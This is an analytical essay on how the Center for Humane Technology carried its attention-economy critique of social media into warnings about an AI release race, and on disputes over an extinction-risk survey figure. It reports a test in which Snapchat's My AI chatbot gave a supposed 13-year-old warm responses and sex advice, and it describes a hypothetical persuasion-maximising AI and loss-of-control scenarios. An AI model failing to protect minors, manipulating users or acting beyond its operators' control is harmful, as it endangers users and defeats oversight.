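# How the Center for Humane Technology carried its critique of social media into the AI race

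## The Center for Humane Technology and the race for attention

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a US nonprofit that studies the commercial incentives behind widely used technologies. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded it in 2018 with Aza Raskin, an interface designer, and Randima Fernando. It became known for arguing that competition for people's attention had pushed social media companies into building harmful products, whether or not anyone at those companies wanted to. In 2023 Harris and Raskin made the same kind of argument about artificial intelligence, saying that competition to release AI systems would end worse than competition for attention had.

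Harris and Raskin's argument about AI draws much of its force from their earlier argument about social media. In 2023, few people had a view on AI laboratories, but most had a phone and some misgivings about it. Harris and Raskin argued that what happened with social media shows what will happen with AI unless incentives change, a claim that might be called the social-media precedent. To judge whether this precedent made the case against racing more persuasive to a general audience, and whether it led them to misread the risk, readers need to know what the original argument was and how well it holds together.

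### From Google to 60 Minutes

Harris performed magic as a child, and he still explains persuasion with card tricks, in which the magician invites you to pick any card but has already arranged which one you will pick. At Stanford he studied in the Persuasive Technology Lab, which researched how software changes people's attitudes and behaviour, and he built a prototype app with a future founder of Instagram. He then dropped out of a master's degree to start a software company. In *The Persuadable Brain*, a talk for Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, Harris (2017) conceded that, despite his altruistic intentions, the company had depended on keeping users' attention fixed on their screens.

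Google bought the company in 2011 and hired him as a product manager. He wrote a 144-page slide deck, *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*, in which he complained that a few people at a few companies were shaping how a billion others think and feel every day. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalls sending it to 50 colleagues and seeing as many as 500 people reading it at once the next day. He says the deck earned him the design ethicist's job. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, also noticed it, but it led to no changes, and Harris quit after three years. He told that part of the story to Anderson Cooper in CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), the script of a *60 Minutes* segment that aired on 9 April 2017.

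In the same segment, Harris called the smartphone a slot machine and said the industry was running a "race to the bottom of the brainstem". The Center for Humane Technology's *Humane Technology on 60 Minutes* credits the broadcast with introducing CHT's work to the world, although CHT did not exist until a year later. Harris was then running Time Well Spent, a campaign for products that respect their users' time. Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a design goal for Facebook in 2018, according to INET's profile of Harris, *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions of two billion*.

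Raskin regrets a design of his own, infinite scroll, which he invented in 2006. It loads more content as the reader nears the bottom of a page. He wanted to spare people from clicking "next", and he recommended it to Twitter and Google as a better interface. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he says he was blind to how little his intentions would matter once companies had a reason to capture attention. He estimates that infinite scroll wastes something like half a million human lifetimes a month, though he says he does not remember the exact number.

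### The race to the bottom of the brain stem

The attention economy is the business of capturing people's limited time and attention and selling it to advertisers. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the scarcity of attention before the web existed, writing in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). According to the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), social media let companies exploit this scarcity one person at a time. A television channel shows everyone the same advertisements and learns little about who is watching, whereas a social platform records what each user watches, clicks and lingers on, then uses that record to hold the user longer and target advertising. CHT's *The Attention Economy*, a guide for young people, lists friends, family, hobbies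 and sleep among the things an app competes against.

Harris gave a full account of where this leads on 25 June 2019, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024) is the official record. Set out as premises, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a limited amount of attention.
2. A platform that sells advertising earns more the more of that attention it holds.
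3. Techniques that work on impulse hold more attention than techniques that leave room for a considered choice.
4. A platform that forgoes such a technique loses attention to rivals that use it.
5. So platforms adopt one technique after another, each reaching further into their users' psychology, and the harms build up.

Harris calls the fifth step the "race to the bottom of the brain stem." He means, figuratively, that platforms compete by appealing to ever more primitive impulses, such as fear, vanity and the craving for a reward. Hardly anyone would dispute the first two premises, so the argument depends mainly on the third and fourth.

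Harris's first examples are small design features. A user who pulls down on a feed to refresh it sometimes gets something new and sometimes nothing, and the same uncertainty keeps people playing slot machines. Popular Science's *Our brains can’t quit our gadgets* reports that Loren Brichter, the engineer who created the gesture, has since called it addictive. Infinite scroll removes the cue to stop. Harris compared it to a glass that someone keeps refilling from below, so that the drinker never reaches the bottom and never asks whether to have another.

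Likes and follower counts go further by getting people hooked on attention from one another. Harris argued that this is easier for a platform than winning each minute of attention with something interesting. Someone who posts a photograph comes back to see how people responded, and the photograph gives other people a reason to come back too. Filters that beautify faces follow the same logic, since apps that have them hold attention better.

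The contest then moved to ranking algorithms, the software that decides which post or video a person sees next. Platforms compete to predict what will hold each person's attention. Harris asked the senators to imagine that a Google server holds a voodoo doll of each user, built from that person's clicks and likes, on which YouTube tests videos to find the one that will keep the real person watching. He also claimed that an algorithm rewarded for watch time will tilt everyone away from calm material and towards what he called "crazytown". In his written testimony, he noted that recommendations drove 70% of YouTube's traffic and concluded that algorithms had taken control of two billion people's thoughts. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures how people reached the videos and doesn't show whether they would have chosen something similar unaided.

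CHT called the combined result "human downgrading". Harris argued that addiction, polarisation, misinformation and teenage depression are one system with one cause, and that each makes the others worse. In his account, shorter attention spans favour shorter messages, short messages about hard problems divide people, and divided people cannot agree on what to do about anything, including technology. He also told the committee that the nation that downgraded its people least would be more productive, so competition with China was a reason for restraint.

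He handled some of the evidence loosely. In the written testimony, "high depressive symptoms" rose 170% among girls aged 13 to 18 between 2010 and 2017. Speaking to the senators, he gave the same 170% figure for girls aged 10 to 14 and blamed social media for the rise. Whether social media caused it at all is much disputed.

Google's witness, Maggie Stanphill, told the subcommittee that the company does not use persuasive technology on YouTube or anywhere else. She pointed to app timers, reminders to take a break, and a change to YouTube that had cut views of borderline and misleading videos from recommendations by more than half in the United States. Senator Brian Schatz pressed her on this and said he did not know what her answer meant. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, suggested that the dispute was partly over the definition of persuasive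 technology, and that companies have a business reason to prefer a narrow one.

The change to YouTube's recommendations is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the race. If Harris was right that extreme videos hold people longest, YouTube had given up some watch time and survived. In *Humane*, a talk that covers most of the same ground as the testimony, Harris granted that YouTube had dealt with its flat-earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine recommendations. But those were the cases that journalists had reported in English, and he asked how many engineers had looked at conspiracy videos in Arabic. On this view, outside pressure can make a company change, one scandal at a time, but the incentive stays the same.

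### Two platforms and 100 hours

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose two platforms without infinite scroll each get 50 hours of their users' attention. If only one adds it, that platform gets 65 hours and the other gets 35. If both add it, each gets 55. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| Hours for one platform | Rival holds back | Rival adds infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|
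| It holds back | 50 | 35 |
| It adds infinite scroll | 65 | 55 |

The table shows that each firm scores higher by adding infinite scroll, whether its rival leaves it out (65 instead of 50) or adds it too (55 instead of 35). Both firms therefore add it, and each ends up with 55.

Together the two firms now hold 110 hours, and the extra ten came out of users' sleep, work or time with friends. Each firm has five more hours to sell than when it started, while the users are harmed. This is external harm, meaning harm to people other than those who profit from causing it. Harris stressed that it also reaches people who don't use the app. They still live under governments that other people elect based on what their feeds recommend, and still send their children to school with the children of parents who picked up anti-vaccine theories online.

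The example is also a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and the group ends up with a worse result than it could have reached. This is true only if the group includes the users, because both firms prefer 55 hours to 50 and have no reason to agree on restraint. Conscientious employees at one company can't change much either. If a designer persuades one platform to drop infinite scroll, the platform loses 20 hours, half of which go to the rival. Harris drew much the same lesson from his years at Google, and told the senators that only pressure from governments, shareholders and the media had ever changed what companies do.

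If building and running infinite scroll costs each firm the equivalent of eight hours' revenue, adding it still pays whatever the rival does (57 against 50 if the rival doesn't add it, 47 against 35 if it does). But both firms now finish on 47, three hours below where they began. Any cost above five hours and below 15 has this effect. The firms are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they themselves lose by racing and would gain from a rule that bound them all. If the feature were cheap, they would lobby against the rule.

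This critique depends on the assumption that products that hold people's attention serve them badly. Gabe Zichermann, who has helped dozens of companies make their products harder to put down, rejected that assumption on *60 Minutes* and said it was ridiculous to ask companies to be "less good at what they do." People may spend longer with a product simply because it is better.

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, a Bank of Canada working paper, show how time spent on a platform can be a poor measure of its quality. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her attention among them. In one version, *a* hours on a platform of addictiveness *d* are worth v(*a* − *d*) to her, where v rises with time spent, but ever more slowly. In effect, the platform wastes her first *d*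 hours. She gets less from it than she would from a less addictive one, yet her next hour there is worth more to her because v is still rising steeply. Addictiveness therefore makes her less willing to join, but keeps her there longer once she has.

Competition has two opposing effects on addictiveness in this model. A user with several platforms to choose from loses little by refusing one of them, which pushes addictiveness down. But each platform can also take hours from the others by becoming more addictive, which pushes it up. Where attention is scarce, the second effect is stronger, and more competition leaves users worse off. Where users have attention to spare, Ichihashi and Kim find that a platform without rivals makes its service highly addictive and that competition improves it. Harris's first premise therefore has to mean that users are close enough to their limit that one platform's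 gain is mostly another's loss, not just that the day has 24 hours. The model also produces the prisoner's dilemma described above, since platforms can end up with more addictive design than is good even for them when that design costs money.

The user in the model foresees the addictiveness and can stay away. Harris's complaint is that people do not foresee it, and without that foresight platforms would have less reason to hold back. However, a platform with an addictive rival does not have to copy it. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a case in which a competitor of Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, and Instagram may do best by showing fewer advertisements. It could give up so much profit this way that it ends up with more usage than before.

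Harris wanted to change the business model. He told the senators that Netflix probably manipulates its users less because they pay a subscription. Ichihashi and Kim's model partly supports him. Platforms that earn only a fixed price gain nothing from making their services addictive, so they don't, although under some conditions users are still better off with free services that make money from their attention. Harris also asked for the law to treat platforms as it treats doctors and lawyers, who may not exploit what they know about the people they serve. In his written testimony, he was surprisingly optimistic about the scale of the task, claiming that only about 1,000 people would need to change what they were doing. But in the two-platform example, neither firm will change unless something binds the other to change too.

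### The Social Dilemma and the calls of January 2023

The argument reached a mass audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary released in 2020. Harris is its main subject, and Raskin also appears. The film mixes interviews with acted scenes of a family and its phones. Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, explains that platforms sell advertisers certainty about what people will do, and that good predictions need a lot of data. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil calls algorithms "opinions embedded in code". Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, put the film's reach at more than 100 million people when he interviewed Harris in March 2026.

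Harris told Hagens that he was not really following AI when, in January 2023, he and Raskin got calls from people inside the AI laboratories. The callers said a huge jump in capability was about to arrive, meaning GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. They said the race between the laboratories was out of control, and they wanted the pair to use their connections to alert Washington and the public. Harris says he asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years did not already have this handled. The account rests on Harris's word, and he tells it in much the same way in both of his 2026 interviews, without naming the callers.

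GPT-4 was a different kind of AI from the ranking algorithms in the Senate testimony, which choose among existing posts. It is generative AI, which produces new material such as text, images, sound or computer code. To build a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, developers train a program on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, developers often learn what it can do only by trying it out. Harris likens the process to growing a digital brain.

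Harris links social media to AI by calling it "a little baby AI". It only chose which posts people saw and in what order, and in his view that was enough to wreck democracies and make a generation anxious. He told Chris Williamson, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that companies autoplay videos because any company that refuses loses to its competitors, and he called this the fundamental problem behind AI as well. After the calls, he and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they heard into a talk, *The AI Dilemma*.

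## What the AI Dilemma talk and the op-eds argued

In early 2023, Harris and Raskin gave an hour-long talk, *The AI Dilemma*, to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast notes in Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The recording was made in San Francisco on 9 March, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023) describes the event as a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of large language models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers.

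Harris told the audience that the calls from the laboratories had felt like hearing from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944 about a Manhattan Project he didn't know existed. He said the callers objected to how companies were deploying AI. Harris and Raskin focused on that objection for most of the talk, and it explains much of what they did and didn't ask for.

### The argument in seven steps

Harris and Raskin began with three "rules of technology", which Raskin repeated at the end. Combined with what they said about social media and AI, the rules make the following argument:

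1. A new technology creates new responsibilities, which the law does not yet cover.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If nobody coordinates the racers, the race ends in tragedy, and no single racer can prevent it.
4. Social media was humanity's first contact with AI. Nobody coordinated the race for attention, and "humanity lost".
5. Generative AI is the second contact, and companies are already racing to release it.
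6. Once a technology is entangled with society, it is very hard to regulate.
7. So society must coordinate the companies before generative AI becomes entangled too.

Raskin illustrated the first rule with photography. He said that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market, and that the lawyer Louis Brandeis then had to invent one almost from scratch. He expected AI to expose similar gaps in the law. Researchers had used it to reconstruct pictures from only the brain scans of people looking at them, and Raskin pointed out that no law protected a person's thoughts.

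The second and third rules turn the race to the bottom of the brain stem into a general law that covers too much. Tractors and spreadsheets gave an advantage to whoever adopted them first, without ending in tragedy. In the race Harris described to the Senate, each platform gained by doing something that hurt other people, so Harris and Raskin needed to show that AI companies would gain in the same way. Their main historical case besides social media was nuclear weapons, which treaties and new institutions had helped confine to nine countries. This suggests that coordination can work, but it doesn't show that races without coordination always end badly.

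The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth step. Harris called the ranking algorithms behind social media "curation AI" and blamed them for much the same harms as in his Senate testimony, from addiction to polarisation. He granted that the companies did connect friends and help small businesses find customers, as they cheerfully claimed. In his view, people had listened to those claims and missed the underlying contest for attention.

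Harris and Raskin described generative AI, or "creation AI", as the second contact. Raskin explained that computer vision, speech recognition and image generation used to be separate fields with separate textbooks. In 2017, researchers invented the transformer, a design that can treat images, sounds and DNA as kinds of language, so an advance in one field became an advance in all of them. As the models grew, they acquired abilities that nobody had predicted. Some suddenly became able to do arithmetic, and others that had been trained to answer questions only in English began to answer them in Persian. Harris and Raskin said that 100 million people had access to ChatGPT before researchers discovered its skill at chemistry.

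These examples suggest why speed itself might be dangerous, since a company that doesn't know what its product can do will know even less if it hurries. On Harris's account, social media did harm in a different way, because engineers had set ranking algorithms to maximise engagement. He said the new systems were "not even optimizing for anything particularly", and the harms he listed were mostly things people could do with them, such as running scams, blackmailing strangers, breaking into computers and writing propaganda to suit each reader. Competitive pressure carries over from social media to AI, but the engagement target mostly doesn't.

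The critique of social media does carry over to what Harris and Raskin called the race to intimacy, in which chatbots compete to be closest to the user. A company that sells companionship gains from a user's attachment much as a platform gains from attention. Raskin imagined a system, "AlphaPersuade", that would learn persuasion by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go. Each player gets a secret topic and tries to make the other say nice things about it. After millions of rounds, he argued, the system would be more persuasive than any human, and companies would use it to win the race to intimacy.

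Entanglement, the point at which a technology is so built into society that it is hard to regulate, makes the argument urgent. Harris said that an 18-year-old without a Snapchat or Instagram account doesn't exist socially, that journalists can't work without Twitter, and that elections now run through social media. The companies had also become so large that closing one would hurt the global economy. If the damage were easy to repair later, losing the first contact would be a reason to watch AI closely but not to act in advance.

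Acting in advance means acting before much harm is visible. Raskin warned the audience that people at cocktail parties would ask them to point to the harm, and that they would struggle to do so, just as critics of social media had struggled to show that a specific post did a specific bad thing. The warning is fair for harms that build up slowly, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because anyone who accepts it can explain away an absence of visible harm. The argument therefore relies heavily on the social-media precedent in place of evidence about AI that did not yet exist.

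### The evidence for a race to release

Harris compared how long products had taken to reach 100 million users: four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half for Instagram and two months for ChatGPT. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that analysts at the bank UBS estimated the last figure from web traffic data. ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time* puts Facebook's time at about five years and notes that it grew in a much earlier era of the web.

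The gap is enormous either way, but it measures how quickly people adopted a product. OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT for years and seen the same rush of users. The figure is better evidence of why rivals would hurry. According to Hu, analysts expected the launch to give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, and the company was already using feedback from its users to train the chatbot.

Harris's second example was Microsoft, which had announced on 28 February that it was bringing its Bing chatbot to the Windows 11 taskbar. He exaggerated when he said every Windows computer now had an access point to an "alien intelligence". Microsoft's *Introducing a big update to Windows 11 making the everyday easier* (2023) stated that users needed a place in the Bing preview, which had a waiting list and had opened to just over a million people. But Microsoft had launched the preview only three weeks earlier,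 and the company promised that hundreds of millions of Windows 11 users would soon have the chatbot.

The third example was Raskin's own test of My AI, a chatbot that Snap had just added to Snapchat, its messaging app popular with teenagers. My AI runs on OpenAI's technology and sits at the top of the user's list of friends. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl and described a planned trip with a man 18 years older whom she had met on the app. My AI responded warmly and never treated the story as a case of grooming. When the supposed girl asked about having sex for the first time, it told her to wait until she was ready, but it also gave advice on setting the mood.

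Harris told the audience that about 100 million of Snapchat's users were under 25, but he didn't mention that very few of them could open My AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Snap had released it only to subscribers who paid $3.99 a month. Harris did mention the limit in a Twitter thread about the same test, which the AI Incident Database preserves in *Snapchat's My AI Reported for Lacking Protection for Children* (Harris, 2023). He put the number of subscribers at 2 million and added that "we can see where this is going."

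He was right about that. Six weeks after the talk, Snap announced that it was opening My AI to everyone (Sternlicht, *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*, 2023). The chatbot had at first been limited to paying users, and Common Sense Media's *My AI* later found that users had to pay to remove it. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging that My AI posed risks to young users (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025). Snap replied that My AI had rigorous safety processes and that the agency lacked concrete evidence, according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

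Raskin's test is good evidence that Snap released a chatbot on a children's app before it could handle an obvious danger, but weaker evidence that rivalry was the reason. Harris said Snap acted because it would otherwise lose to companies that did the same, but he was inferring the motive from the timing. Snap told Fortune that AI could help friends form deeper connections, and a company with no rivals might also have launched a feature that brought in subscriptions. Harris's explanation is still plausible, given how many companies added chatbots to their products within weeks of one another.

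He backed it up by claiming that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had described the company's pace as frantic, and that 30 people were working on making AI more capable for every one working on safety. The video's source list, in Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), has an entry for Nadella but none for the ratio.

### What Harris and Raskin set aside, and what they asked for

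Harris and Raskin told the audience that they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse", though Raskin called it a real and significant concern. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Raskin described the standard story, in which an AI becomes smarter than humans, starts improving itself and then grants a wish in a disastrous way. For example, someone asks to be the richest person in the world, and the AI kills everyone else. This is an extreme case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

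Harris and Raskin still invoked the risk of human extinction. Harris opened with a survey figure, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI, and asked who would board a plane if half its engineers saw the same chance of a crash. Near the end, he returned to the plane and said that companies were racing to load humanity onto it. Raskin also described models that generate their own training data and speed up computer code, and concluded that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", whereas AI makes stronger AI. A listener could reasonably have thought that the talk was about extinction, although hardly anything between the two mentions of the plane explains how extinction would happen.

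Their requests fit the more modest version. The main one was to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, which Harris said AI safety researchers thought would help most. He said explicitly that he didn't want to stop research or stop people from building AI. He compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground, which countries had agreed to restrict. He also wanted AI companies to show that their products were safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. These measures would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control inside a laboratory.

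Raskin relayed two more specific proposals. "Know your customer" rules would require a company to establish who was getting a model before handing it over. A liability rule would make the company pay for harm the model caused, even after a leak. He had in mind a model that Facebook had released to researchers 13 days earlier through what he called a perfunctory application form, and that had leaked onto the message board 4chan within days.

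The pair also wanted the heads of the main laboratories to discuss AI with safety experts and civic figures on national television. Their model was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched, and the panel discussion that followed. Harris admitted that, beyond this, they didn't know the answers.

By May, Harris was open to slowing some AI development as well as its release. In the interview *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially* (Harris and Frueh, 2023), he discussed the gap between the pace of technology and the ability of institutions to cope with it. He said that closing the gap meant either slowing some development, as an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" had proposed, or making governments much faster.

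### "Aren't we just going to lose to China?"

Harris raised this objection himself, and he and Raskin had four replies. The first was that careless release would make America lose. Harris argued that social media had made American society incoherent and that an incoherent democracy can't compete. He had said much the same to senators in 2019. The second reply was that the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe and wasn't releasing them to its own people, because it couldn't be sure of stopping the models from discussing Tiananmen Square.

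Raskin gave the third, saying researchers had told him that China often follows American work closely and benefits from models that American companies publish or leak, so slower release would slow China as well. Finally, Harris said US export controls were already holding back Chinese progress on advanced AI. America could therefore do its research as fast as possible, release less and keep its lead.

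Raskin's reply is the most useful of the four, because it gives someone who cares only about beating China a reason to want slower release. Its strength depends on how much China learns from published models and how much it could work out on its own. The reply about Chinese censorship described a policy that Beijing could change at any time. Harris's first reply will convince only those who already agree with him about what social media did to democracy. The overall conclusion assumes that companies can hold back their products without slowing their research.

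### Two essays, 14 months apart

Two weeks after the talk, Harris and Raskin repeated its argument in a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) kept the talk's plane analogy and its ideas of first and second contact and entanglement. Harris's solo essay for *The Economist* in May 2024, *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* (Harris, 2024), kept curation AI and creation AI but changed most of the argument around them.

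| | Talk, March 2023 | *New York Times*, March 2023 | *The Economist*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Survey figure near the start and end | Survey figure at the start | Absent |
| Social breakdown | Propaganda, "reality collapse" | Most of the essay | Disinformation, loss of shared reality |
| Consumer harm | Snapchat test, voice-cloning scams | Absent | Scams, fake nude images, blackmail |
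| China | Four replies | First reply only | Absent |
| Why regulation is hard | Entanglement | Entanglement | Poor understanding, company lobbying |
| Main request | Slower public release | Time to upgrade institutions | Liability for companies |

Harari influenced the first essay, whose central argument is his remark, included in the talk, that AI is to the virtual and symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. According to the essay, law, money, religion and friendship all depend on language, so a machine that masters language can manipulate all of them. The essay also describes democracy as a conversation that can't survive if people no longer know who or what is shaping it.

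This argument would hold without a race, because a single company with no competitors could build a machine that manipulates people through language and endanger democracy just as much. Harari and colleagues say that companies are in a race, but they leave out the talk's evidence for it, which was the user numbers, Windows and Snapchat. In the essay, competition matters mainly because it sets the pace. They want AI to enter people's lives no faster than cultures can absorb it, and their first request to world leaders is to buy time.

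The essay relies on the threat of extinction even less than the talk did. The three raise it in the first paragraph, where it gives readers a reason to continue. After that, they come closest to explaining how AI might kill people when they say it could persuade humans to do any shooting for it. None of what they say about language and democracy depends on the survey figure.

In *The Economist*, Harris dropped extinction and China and relied on harms that had already happened. Criminals were cloning the voices of relatives to cheat elderly people, teenagers were the targets of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs, and blackmailers were using fake audio. The talk had treated social media mainly as a warning about AI, but in the essay Harris argued that AI also makes social media worse, because a few people can now produce disinformation that used to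 take many.

Harris made his boldest claim for the social-media precedent in this essay. To those who thought it too early to know how generative AI would affect society, he replied that "we can predict the outcome now" by looking at the incentives, as close observers had done with social media. But the incentive he identified, pressure to be first to market, is much less specific than the pressure to maximise engagement. An observer who knows that a platform is paid for attention can predict infinite scroll, but a company's desire to be first is grounds for predicting haste and not much about what will go wrong. Most of the harms in the essay also come from criminals and bullies who misuse AI, so hasty companies are at most part of the cause.

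These harms are the best documented in any of the three versions, and the easiest for a court or legislature to deal with. They are also very different from the extinction risk in the plane analogy, since someone could want strict penalties for voice-cloning scams and still think that AI poses no threat to civilisation.

### Who gains from the race

In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan found it "rather impressive" that Harris and Raskin could discuss a race dynamic without discussing the political economy of the technology sector, meaning who owns and finances the companies and who gains from how they operate. He called the talk a prime example of "tech humanism", but he saw a lot of value in it, particularly in what it said about intimacy.

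Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel had made a similar criticism of CHT in their 2018 *Guardian* essay, *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*. They argued that tech humanists blame products for damaging people's minds and propose designing them better, but leave a few billionaires in control of everyone's digital lives. Their example was Zuckerberg's adoption of "time well spent". Users were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, but the company was steering them towards exchanges with close friends, which gave it better data for targeting advertisements. Facebook could therefore present the change as reform while becoming more profitable.

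By 2023 part of that criticism was out of date. Harris and Raskin were asking for liability rules and international institutions, which go well beyond design. But Carrigan's complaint was about their explanation, which affects the remedy. Harris told the audience that companies were in the race "not because they want to be", and that the way out was a negotiated agreement. An agreement makes sense if racing leaves the companies worse off. But companies that gain from racing, like the two platforms that added infinite scroll cheaply, have no reason to negotiate, so someone else has to impose the rules.

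Microsoft, for example, had just announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, as Hu reported, and weeks later it was putting a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology into Windows. Fear of Google may have hurried Microsoft, but the company also stood to earn a return on its investment. Harris said in the talk that only the largest laboratories could afford billion-dollar computing clusters, and that five people at five companies shouldn't decide humanity's future, but he presented these points as reasons to worry and didn't use them to explain the race.

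Two years later, in *Ask Us Anything 2025*, Harris and Raskin (2025) gave a fuller explanation. A student had written in to their podcast to say that profit seemed too simple a reason for companies to keep releasing harmful products. They agreed, and Raskin said it was a pet peeve of theirs that people reduced the companies' incentives to profit. Harris described a cycle in which a company launches an impressive model, attracts millions of users, and points to those users to raise billions from investors. It spends the money on talented engineers, chips and data centres, and the users also generate training data. The company uses all of this to train a bigger model, and the cycle starts again.

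On this account the companies want dominance, and many accept losses to get it. Harris thought fear played a part too, because an executive who believes the winner will rule over everyone else will treat lawsuits, lost jobs and even teenage suicides as acceptable collateral damage. The cycle also explains why companies give expensive chatbots to children, who have no money but form lasting habits and supply data that rivals don't have.

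This partly answers Carrigan's objection, because investors and their money are now part of the explanation. But it departs less from the profit motive than Raskin suggested. Investors pay for dominance because they expect it to be profitable eventually, and Harris himself said there were dollars at the end of the rainbow. The fear of ending up under someone else's power is a different motive, and paying the companies differently would not remove it. Raskin also pointed out that good intentions had made the race worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't developing AI safely, and their company became another competitor.

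The explanation is also hard to reconcile with two of the pair's own proposals. Harris had argued in *The Economist* that companies would take safety seriously only if they faced meaningful financial losses. Raskin was now saying that the prize was so large that lawsuits didn't deter them. In the same episode, Harris announced CHT's support for the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would make companies liable for harm from defective AI products. Harris and Raskin can both be right only if the damages are far larger than any the companies have faced so far.

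The other difficulty is that slower release could also slow research. In his answer about China, Harris had said that America could hold back its products and still do its research as fast as possible. But if the cycle works as he described it in 2025, a company that holds back a product also gives up the users, investment and data it needs to train the next model.

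## The disputed extinction statistic and the charge of panic

Harris's opening claim in *The AI Dilemma*, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI, soon spread beyond the talk. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the optimistic news site Warp News, Sundin (2023) credited Harris with giving the claim momentum and noted that the physicist Max Tegmark had repeated it in *Time*. The figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. Harris and Raskin described the survey loosely, and their critics also made mistakes about it.

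### How 162 answers became half of AI researchers

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) records 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. To keep the questionnaire short, the group asked only random subsets of respondents many of the questions.

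Harris's figure comes from a question that asked respondents for the probability, with no time limit, of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Of the 162 people who answered, 81 put the probability at 10% or more. AI Impacts asked two similar questions, and Sundin reports how many people answered each.

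| Outcome in question, 2022 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Fewer than half |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% |

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who fact-checked the claim, noted that only 81 people had given 10% or more. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes her and calls it quite a stretch to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers. But every opinion poll uses a few people to estimate the views of many. For a random sample of 162, the margin of error on a 50% result is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162), or about 8 percentage points, so the true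 share would probably lie between 42% and 58%.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes the 83% of people who didn't reply have views like those of the people who did. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if all the nonrespondents would have put the risk below 10%, to 91%, if all of them would have put it at 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the 8-point margin doesn't help locate the true share between them.

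Sundin divided the 162 answers by the number of people AI Impacts had contacted and reported a response rate of 4%, which is misleading because most respondents never saw the question. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) made the same mistake and gave a figure of 3%, which matches the 149 answers to a different question.

Sundin also objected that Harris had chosen the question on which the estimated risk was twice as high. The median doubled from 5% on the "extremely bad" question to 10% on Harris's, but the share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 48% to 50%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a handful of them can move the median from 5% to 10%.

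It is still strange that the narrower question got the higher median, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that this could be chance, because different people answered the two questions, or that people may find a specific story more likely than a general one.

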